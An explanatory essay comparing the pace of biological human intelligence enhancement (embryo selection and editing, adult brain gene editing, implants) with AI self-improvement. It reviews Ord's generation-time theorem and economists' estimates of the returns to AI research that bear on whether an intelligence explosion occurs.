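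The editor may also change DNA in the wrong place. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing an unwanted change, ten edits would leave the rest of the genome intact about 90% of the time, but 100 edits only 37% of the time. Stem cells might solve much of this problem. A laboratory could edit a large number of them, read their DNA, keep a line with the intended changes and no others, and then turn it into eggs or sperm. Progress in making eggs from stem cells could therefore speed up editing too.

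Even a perfect edit can have unwanted effects, because most variants influence several traits. The link between higher intelligence and less disease is encouraging, but it is an average over people with ordinary mixtures of variants. Visscher and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict what a new combination would do before birth, and that an embryo with a very large change in one trait might not survive.

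The biggest uncertainty is how far the predictions hold. Within the human range, adding up the small effects of many variants works well. GeneSmith and kman's model does this for the whole genome and arrives at a possible IQ of about 900. They don't believe that figure, and compare it to reaching the Moon by climbing a very tall ladder, but they expect editing to produce people more able than anyone who has ever lived. That seems plausible, but existing data can't show where the sum stops predicting well, because they come only from people within the human range.

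Visscher and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by allowing only combinations of protective variants that some living person might already have. For example, about one person in two billion should have all ten protective variants for Alzheimer's disease. This rule would be sensible for disease, but for intelligence it would keep edited children within the present human range and rule out the jump that enthusiasts hope for.

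Besides disputing the technical assumptions, critics object on legal, ethical and safety grounds. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* describes the proposal as eugenics and points out that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues that heritable editing should not be used for at least ten years, because there is little medical need for it, its safety is unproven and the ethical questions remain open. One safety concern is mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells receive the edit.

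Newer gene-editing tools make fewer mistakes. The first CRISPR editors cut both strands of DNA, and the cell often repaired the break badly. Base editors change one letter without cutting both strands. Dieter Egli's team has tried base editing in human embryos, and news reports praised its "startling precision". The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticises the coverage for making the technology look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports. A method that works at one or two places in the genome may still fail when used at a hundred.

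Public opposition might not last. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, and notes that IVF was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978. In one international survey, 64% of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. One permissive country could start using these techniques, and others might follow for fear of falling behind.

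### Editing adult brains

GeneSmith and kman proposed editing genes in the brains of adults, including AI safety researchers. They wanted something faster than embryo selection because they thought advanced AI might arrive before the resulting children were old enough to help make it safe.

An adult brain has roughly 200 billion cells to edit, while an embryo starts as one. One plan is to pack the instructions for a gene editor into tiny bubbles of fat, like those in the Pfizer and Moderna COVID vaccines, and inject them into the blood. Each brain cell that absorbed a bubble would build the editor, which would then edit the cell's DNA. Most such bubbles end up in the liver, where they are useful mainly for treating liver diseases. The rest have to get past the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain. One research group attached a small protein to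 the bubbles so that a receptor on the barrier would carry them across. Getting bubbles across once is much easier than safely reaching most of the brain with enough editors to make hundreds of changes in every cell.

The expected gains depend on several guesses. GeneSmith and kman assume that half of the edits succeed in an average cell, that each has half the effect it would have had in an embryo, that current tools can reach 90% of the variants, and that unsafe targets and unwanted changes reduce the benefit a little further. Together, these assumptions leave an adult with 21% of the benefit of perfect edits in an embryo. The variants known in 2023 might have added 30 points in an embryo, and so about six in an adult. The pair estimate that 2,500 edits could add over 100 points if researchers had DNA and test scores from three million people instead of about 135,000.

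The weakest of these guesses is that an edit keeps half its effect in an adult. Studies find variants by comparing people who have carried them since conception. Many of these variants probably act by shaping the brain as it grows, and editing them at 30 doesn't repeat that growth. If edits kept 5% of their effect instead of 50%, the gain of 100 points would shrink to 10, even with perfect delivery. GeneSmith and kman acknowledge substantial uncertainty about this and have no experiment that would settle it.

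Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who promotes human enhancement, favors changing embryos. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares many approaches in what he calls a "table of made-up numbers", and other estimates in this field are also uncertain. He thinks changing embryos is quite likely to work and would also reduce disease. He concedes that it can't help anyone already alive and that researchers would learn from each attempt more slowly than engineers learn from a new device.

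### Brain implants

Implants are easier to revise than a child's genes. An engineer can replace a chip next year and update its software tonight, so implants could in principle improve at something like the pace of electronics.

Brain implants are currently used to treat illness and disability. Stimulators relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and experimental implants let paralysed people move a cursor or a robot arm, write by imagining the pen strokes, or speak through a computer. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported speech implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. That is a great help to someone who can't speak, but someone who can already talk and type would gain nothing from it.

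Bostrom doubted that implants would add enough to healthy eyes and ears to justify the surgery. He also doubted that people could download knowledge directly from each other. As *SRG 4* summarises his argument, each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no common format. Computers can share files because they follow the same standards, but the pattern of activity that represents "treaty" in one brain may mean nothing in another.

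Advocates of implants reply that the brain could learn to use a new channel. People with cochlear implants learn to understand speech from a signal much cruder than a healthy ear provides. With enough connections, they argue, a person might learn to use outside memory or another mind as easily as one half of the brain uses the other. But about 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain, while the implants companies are now testing in people have about a thousand to a few thousand electrodes. Closing that gap would take roughly 16 doublings of the number of electrodes, and each step has to be safe inside a living brain.

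Another reply is that implants would connect people to AI, so human ability would rise as AI improves. Pearce expects something like this and calls the contrast between biological and artificial superintelligence a possible "false dichotomy". A reader in the discussion of SRG 4 argued that a team of humans and steadily improving AI has no upper limit. Another reader answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI, and I think that is right. If the AI does the hard thinking, an implant changes how quickly its owner gets the answer, and a screen already delivers answers faster than most people can check them.

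### Sudden gains and shorter waits

Iterated selection and large-scale embryo editing could both produce a sudden gain. If the first child born after five rounds of selection had an expected IQ 30 points above average, that gain would equal a century of the Flynn effect at its old rate. But the child would need 25 years to become a researcher, and a few hundred such children would hardly change the average IQ of a large country.

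The gain might still be gradual. Two rounds are easier than five, and ten edits are easier than a hundred, so the weaker versions should come first, as Christiano expects with AI. A responsible clinic would also want to see healthy children from small changes before trying large ones. But a scientist might ignore the rules, as He Jiankui did. In 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. He had worked outside China's regulations and went to prison for it. A reckless scientist with better tools could go straight to a large change, though probably for only a few children.

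Gene editing in adults is the one proposal that could be both sudden and fast. If it worked, scientists could measure its effects within months or a few years, improve the next treatment and give it to people who were already experts. Enhanced biologists could then work on their own enhancement, as Pearce hopes. But of all the proposals, it has the least evidence that a large gain is possible. Better implants and more accurate polygenic scores would mostly bring modest gains sooner.

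### How much AI could help

AI already contributes to this research. Conception uses deep-learning models, along with other methods, to compare its laboratory-grown cells with cells from human ovaries. Visscher and colleagues expect new computational methods to help identify which variants cause disease. AI could also help design more accurate editors, or bubbles that reach the brain.

These are real bottlenecks, but removing them would leave others. Suppose a method of enhancing embryos needs 15 years of laboratory research, ten years of safety studies and 25 years for the first children to grow up and train as researchers. If AI made the laboratory research ten times as fast, the total would fall from 50 years to 36.5. If it made the laboratory research instantaneous, 35 years would remain. Experiments would still take time, because immature eggs have to grow and pregnancy can't be made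 much shorter than nine months.

Pearce's answer to the safety studies is to use simulation, since a good enough model could test thousands of gene combinations before anyone tried one. But researchers would have to check the model against real people before trusting its predictions about genetic changes that nobody has ever carried. An AI that could reliably predict how thousands of altered genes build a mind would already be far better than any human at biology, the science needed to enhance people.

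AI would shorten the wait most for gene editing in adults, because researchers wouldn't have to wait for a child to grow up. They could test new delivery methods in mice every few weeks, and an AI might learn a lot from each test. Even then, the first volunteers would take a permanent risk with their healthy brains, and doctors would have to monitor them for years for signs of cancer or slowly developing damage before offering the treatment widely.

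## How long one round of improvement takes

The clearest difference between the AI and biological routes is how long one round of improvement takes. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) centres on this length, which Good left open, and calls it the generation time, meaning the time from one improver to the next. AI rounds range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for new kinds of chip-making machine. Enhanced adults could start work on the next improvement within a few years, but a round that depends on enhancing a child always takes about 25 years because the child has to grow up.

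### Three kinds of growth

Let A be some measure of how capable AI is. If A grows exponentially, it rises by the same percentage every year. If the percentage itself keeps rising without limit, growth is faster than exponential. Some curves of this faster kind stay finite at every date. Others reach infinity at a particular date, which Ord calls singular growth. Here is an invented example of each:

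| Year | Exponential | Faster than exponential, always finite | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | 10 |
| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | infinite |

The first curve doubles every year and the second squares every year. The third is 10 ÷ (5 − t), where t is years since the start, so it becomes infinite at five years. It trails the other two for most of that time, overtakes the exponential about nine weeks before the end, and overtakes the squaring curve in the last tenth of a second. So singular growth can look slow until very late, and growth can be enormous without ever becoming infinite.

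Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A predicted infinity marks a date by which the model must have stopped working. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a singular curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed and the population is still finite, but such a curve can describe growth well for a long time before it fails.

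### What the usual equation leaves out

Recent models of self-improving AI often use this equation:

growth rate of A = k × A^r

The growth rate here is the amount by which A rises per year, not a percentage. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly present ability affects further progress. A rises in a straight line when r is 0, grows exponentially when r is 1, and reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. Economists also use r for the returns to research effort, which is a different quantity with the same threshold of 1.

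The equation therefore has no setting that gives the second curve in the table, as the doubling times show. On the third curve, where r = 2, the first doubling takes 2.5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all of them together take five years. With r = 1.001, each doubling takes 99.93% as long as the last. If the first took a year, the curve would still reach infinity, after about 1,443 years.

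Ord's missing case is

growth rate of A = k × A × log A

which gives the second curve. Its doublings take 1 year, then 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32. They keep getting shorter, but so slowly that their total has no upper limit. Growth like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of how many others there were, because researchers pick up a little from each other's work.

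Under the usual equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The equation implies that A will eventually become infinite, but if the percentage kept rising by ten points a month, A would always stay finite. Ord accepts that this case, which the equation leaves out, is narrow, because a small rise in the difficulty of finding ideas would eliminate it. He thinks it would matter little if improvements fed back continuously.

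### What infinite growth requires

In practice, feedback happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. A smooth equation is good enough for steps that short, but the steps in AI development may last months.

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ the gains from them. Ord proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

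- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

To produce an infinite result in a finite time, infinitely many rounds of improvement have to fit into that time, and their gains have to add up to more than any fixed amount. A finite number of rounds can't produce an infinite result, however large each gain is, and infinitely many rounds can't either if their gains total only ten units.

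Ord illustrates the first condition with a simplified version of a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The time remaining after each round equals the length of that round, so the total approaches four years without passing it. The tenth round would take about a day and a half. The twentieth would take two minutes, which is too short to design, manufacture and install the new generation of chips it would require.

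Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used continuous equations and assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. His equations reach infinity after 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on how much money goes into artificial researchers. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. For the 11-year case, he expected only that the research community, human and artificial together, could grow at least a hundredfold.

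Ord's theorem separates singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, from growth that doesn't. Two of his examples show that singular growth can still be much the slower of the two for years. In the first, which is not singular, the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. A never reaches infinity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n to A, which reaches infinity after about a century. A million rounds take 14.4 years in the first case and 13.5 in the second. By then A is too large to write out in the first case but has risen by only about 14 in the second, so the first would be far more dangerous to live through. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing why generation time matters than for predicting how much AI will change in any particular decade.

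A few years of data also cannot show which side of the line a process is on, because both conditions depend on all later rounds. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### A shortest possible round

If no round can be shorter than some minimum, the first condition fails and A can't reach infinity. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, since each kind of improvement seems to involve some unavoidable delay.

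But growth can still be very fast with a minimum round length. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds take 3.75 years, and from then on speed doubles every three months. After ten years, speed has doubled 29 times, to about 540 million times its starting value.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. Any delay, however short, removes the infinity. But with a three-month delay and an illustrative feedback strength, the logarithm of software quality would eventually double about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had become 100 times as good would be 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later and 100 million times as good after another 6.4 months. They don't offer these figures as a forecast.

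Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and rounds get shorter. The percentage growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

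This assumes every round raises A by the same percentage. If each round adds 10% and rounds shrink from a year to a month, growth rises from 10% a year to about 214% a year and then holds steady. The ceiling might be well below the best possible mind, because silicon chips, neural networks or the available data could reach their limits first.

Ord also warns that a measure can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. The average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, which for a narrow task only means that it is 100% reliable. He thinks the time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time, is somewhat similar. It could become infinite while the AI still lacked abilities the test doesn't cover.

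In July 2026 Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because AI could still make research ten times as fast. That would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the curve of progress kept the same shape.

### AI rounds, from seconds to decades

AI research consists of several loops that run at very different speeds. The fastest loop changes only the software around a model, such as the instructions it receives and the program that lets it use tools. A model can rewrite these in seconds and test the result immediately. Ord expects this loop to quickly run out of improvements if the model stays the same.

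Training a new model takes months, and better chips take longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that production of a new chip design can begin within weeks, but they estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes about a year. New factories take years. Ord adds that a successor to the machines that now print the finest circuits would take decades.

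A company can improve its software many times while a factory is being built, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software loop first. Better AI might then shorten the slower loops, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories.

How fast software can improve depends largely on how long training takes. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the training time for a leading model at about three months. Training runs have been getting longer, whereas singular growth would require them to get shorter. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, training a leading model would now take about five months. Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later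 with improved chips and methods.

However, developers choose how long training runs last, and they would choose shorter runs if a model were likely to be out of date within weeks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which training becomes 30 times as efficient. A developer could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

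Retraining may slow the acceleration of software progress only modestly. In Forethought's central case, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If developers also have to retrain, they need a sixth doubling, which they use to halve the training time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer.

Retraining slows progress much more if AI research becomes fully automated while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simple models, software reaches infinity after five months if new methods take effect immediately. If developers have to retrain, it takes 16 months when the first run lasts 100 days and ten months when it lasts 30 days. Infinity here stands for the end of the explosion, and the result depends on training times shrinking towards zero. The comparison counts against the most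 abrupt scenarios, because if automated researchers arrived suddenly, developers would have had little reason to shorten their training runs beforehand.

Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs first become shorter or developers find large gains that don't require a new model. Davidson and colleagues also think that Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes to days, is now very unlikely, because training takes months and the supply of compute is limited.

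### A round that lasts a childhood

On the biological route, a round ends only when the enhanced child is old enough to do research. Twenty-five years is a reasonable assumption for pregnancy, childhood and training. If better schooling cut this to 20, a century would fit five rounds instead of four.

A larger gain doesn't necessarily make the next round shorter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes this point about AI, where each new system may also take more work to check than the last. Children are the extreme case, since a child with an IQ of 160 takes as long to grow up as any other. The biological route therefore can't meet Ord's first condition while it depends on children growing up.

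Iterated selection doesn't remove the wait. If a laboratory ran five generations of embryos in five years, the full round would take 30 years instead of 25 and might raise IQ by as much as 30 points instead of about six. But these generations aren't rounds in Ord's sense, because embryos can't do research. The same scientists select every generation using the same polygenic score.

Ordinary scientists, probably with help from AI, would go on improving the scores and the editing tools while the first enhanced children grew up, so children born later could gain more. The 25-year wait delays only the contribution of the enhanced people themselves. But an intelligence explosion through biological enhancement depends on that contribution. Without it, biological enhancement is an ordinary technology that improves as fast as other people can improve it.

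Enhancing adults would remove the wait. If it took two years to treat a group of scientists, measure the effect and design a better treatment, 12 rounds would fit into 25 years.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that every round on either route raises ability by 10%. After 25 years:

- People who enhance their children have completed one round, and ability is 1.1 times what it was.
- Adults with two-year rounds have completed 12, and ability is about 3.1 times what it was (1.1¹²).
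- AI with six-month rounds has completed 50, and ability is about 117 times what it was (1.1⁵⁰).

There is no evidence that a round of AI improvement and a round of human enhancement would produce equal gains, and there is no common unit for comparing them. But AI could go through so many more rounds that it could gain much less from each and still keep up. For example, fifty AI rounds of 0.2% each would match one human round of 10%.

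The more serious problem is that gains may shrink. If AI's first round added 10% and each later gain was 90% as large as the one before, 50 rounds would multiply its ability by about 2.6, instead of the 117 that a constant 10% gain would give. No number of further rounds would bring the total to 2.7, so Ord's second condition would fail however short the rounds became.

### Fast progress in small steps

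Short rounds can explain why AI would improve quickly, but they don't produce a discontinuity by themselves. In the example, AI's ability rises 117-fold without any single step larger than 10%. Davidson and colleagues point out that an explosion would be sudden only if the rounds were short and each brought a large improvement. Even in the software explosion that Forethought describes, ability grows through ordinary improvements that feed back into research, without a jump.

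Iterated selection could have the opposite pattern, with one large gain and then a long wait before it affected research.

However, shorter rounds would enlarge the jump that outsiders see if a laboratory keeps its intermediate models private. Suppose its rounds shrink from six months to one week, each still makes its AI 10% more capable, and it releases a model only every six months. It would complete 26 rounds between releases, making its AI about 12 times as capable. At the old pace, that gain would have taken 13 years. Outsiders would see it all in one release, even though each round added only 10%.

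## Whether better AI speeds up AI research enough

Short rounds won't take AI far if each one gains much less than the last. Whether the gains shrink depends on two things. Better AI can do more research on the same chips, but the research also gets harder because people find the easiest improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and matching the size of a model to the amount of data it learns from.

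Farming, drug development and computer hardware have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI research could be different because its workforce could grow very quickly. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. If AI matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power to run than it does now, those chips could do the work of about 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If the software then became 100 times as efficient, the same chips could do the work of 100 times as many people, an increase that took seventy years for human researchers in the United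 States.

### The threshold at r = 1

Economists summarise the balance between the two forces with a single number, r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Efficiency doubles when software gets the same results from half the compute. This r is different from the exponent r in the growth equation that Ord criticises.

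Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency r times, so doubling efficiency once takes 2^(1/r) times as much cumulative effort. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled since then, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

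length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, the work and the workforce grow equally fast, and every doubling takes the same time. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. At r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, the first five go like this:

| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
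|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.8 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.8 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 6 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 6 | 19.7 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 59 |

In all three cases the software ends up 32 times as efficient, but getting there takes about three times as long at r = 0.7 as at r = 1.5. If r stayed at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after 29 months. But r has to fall below 1 eventually, since software can't improve without limit.

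The formula assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. If they partly duplicate each other's work, r has less effect on how quickly doubling times change, whether it is above or below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, allows for this by multiplying the exponent by a factor p, which leaves the threshold at r = 1. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last at r = 1.5, and 1.16 times as long at r = 0.7.

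### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If a field's software becomes four times as efficient while its research effort doubles, efficiency has doubled twice, so r is 2.

Daniel Eth and Davidson published an influential estimate for Forethought in March 2025, using measurements from several fields with very different rates of progress. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. It halved every four to six months for translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though those figures are rougher and cover shorter periods. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months, and the work that a dollar buys from a finished model doubled about every four. The second figure partly reflects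 cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so Eth and Davidson settled on six months for both kinds of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of researchers in each field and concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, with r between 1 and 4.

Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill counted the people publishing papers in three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. An earlier study by Ege Erdil, Ho and another colleague found a lower value for computer chess.

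| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Mainly computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and the one for language models, which matter most here, is well above it. But three of the five ranges include values below 1, and the ranges cover only the uncertainties the researchers could quantify.

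The estimate of r depends heavily on which measure of software progress is used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for training language models at small scale, to tenfold a year, for everything developers do to improve them. Staff at the leading companies has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, which would put r at 0.5 using the lower estimate and 2.7 using the higher one.

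A more serious problem is that compute grew along with research effort throughout the period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, only help much in large training runs. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of about 7,000-fold in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold would have been available without larger training runs. If that small part were all that continued once the stock of chips stopped growing, r would be about 0.1. This is an extreme reading, because today's chips already allow large training runs, and researchers could keep finding methods that work well at that scale. Still, the study gives good reason to think that r would be lower with fixed compute than it has been.

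Other omissions may make these estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, and a single innovation of this kind often improves performance in its own area as much as training with five times the compute. Most also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to more researchers. If one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones can't, this underestimates what better AI adds.

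### How much progress could fit into a year

Even if r is above 1, progress may hit a limit before it gets very fast. Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Holding compute fixed, they estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one year.

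Davidson and Houlden's model begins with a single jump in the pace of research, because the company suddenly has 900 times as much research labour. The pace rises by much less than 900 times because the researchers all share the same chips for experiments. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall AI progress would go 2 to 20 times as fast. From this and other evidence, they assumed that software progress would go 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

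The size of this jump matters as much as r. They assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut that to 11 days. If r stayed at exactly 1, efficiency would then double 32 times in the first year instead of four. This would be eight years of software progress, or about four years of overall progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to software and the rest to compute. So r doesn't have to be above 1 to get three years of progress in one year. At r = 0.7, by the simple formula, efficiency would double only about eight times, which is about one year of overall progress. At r = 1.5, all later doublings would happen within the first two months, and only a limit on how good software can get would stop them.

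Davidson and Houlden put that limit at 6 to 16 further factors of ten, partly by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. They also assumed that r falls steadily towards zero as the software approaches the limit. These assumptions make ten years of progress in one year much less likely than three. Recent progress has been about a factor of ten a year, so to fit ten years into one, the limit would have to be more than ten factors of ten away, and r would have to stay high for most of that distance. They admit that their estimate of the limit involves a fair amount of guesswork, and they put little faith in the exact probabilities.

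Three to ten years of AI progress in one year would be very fast. Getting from GPT-2, which mostly wrote nonsense, to ChatGPT took three years. But the speedup need not be sudden, because the pace would jump at the start only if AI went quickly from helping with research to doing all of it. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI took over the research gradually, and reached much the same conclusion.

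### Tasks that resist automation

All these calculations assume that AI does all AI research, but even a small share left to people could delay the rest. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Narayanan expects that AI will eventually do any task that people understand well enough to specify, and that people will do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise.

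The usual models treat research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, on that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, therefore separates two ways in which AI can improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

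Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in AI research at almost no cost. All the human researchers can then move to the remaining 10%, which get ten times as much attention. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, it can go at most ten times as fast. If more of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another, the limit is higher, about 370 times under Tadepalli's central assumption. Nobody has measured how far one kind of work can substitute for another in AI research.

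If AI learns to do more tasks but still needs as much computing power to run, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more work, so each task gets less of it. Research is then limited to what people and chips can supply together, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

So progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. The returns on efficiency are r again, but measured on the cost of running a model rather than training it. The returns on capability are the number of times that the limit set by human work doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli's central estimates are:

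- **Capability: 3.45**, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.
- **Efficiency: 1.07**, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability figure comes from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined this with data on how long research tasks take people, and estimated that each doubling lets AI do 60% of the work that still needs a person. If people still do 20% of the work, one doubling leaves them 8% and the next about 3%. The 60% estimate relies on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of over one hour lowers it to 30%, and lowers the returns on capability to about 1.4.

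Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs within their likely ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, only capability returns were above 1 in 37%, only efficiency returns were in 7%, and neither was in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges come from sparse, noisy historical data.

Efficiency is the main unknown because its central value is close to 1 and the evidence on it varies widely. In one source, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test falls 3.2-fold a year, but Gundlach's figure for improvements that don't depend on scale is only about 1.1-fold a year. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty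 about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

An explosion in this sense could still be slow. At r = 1.07, each doubling of efficiency takes about 96% as long as the last. If the first took six months, it would be more than five years before doublings took three months. Values of 1.07 and 0.99 fall on opposite sides of the threshold but would be hard to tell apart for years. How fast AI improves over the next few years depends more on whether r is close to 1.5 than on whether it is just above or below 1.

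The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and the possibility that AI takes over every task. In the model, an AI that judges what to research better than any human counts only as a cheaper researcher, although in scenarios such as *AI 2027* that judgement is one of the main causes of the explosion.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, thinks the evidence is clearly against an intelligence explosion soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he argues that, on the best current data, the feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

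Naam's chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop's strength is the product of three quantities:

1. how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises, which is r;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. With full automation, as Eth and Davidson assume, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. The second and third quantities then multiply to 1, so only r matters. While people still do much of the research, the product of those two quantities can be far lower. If r is 1.2 and the product of all three is only 0.1 to 0.2, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about 6% to 12%, compared with 100% under full automation.

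Naam can therefore reach his conclusion without assuming a much lower r than others do. He mainly disagrees about how much today's AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues measure this as the rise in research productivity for each point AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The loop would sustain itself at 15% a point. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. The loop would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. With the same threshold, Naam's figure of five to ten times would correspond to 1.5% to 3% a point.

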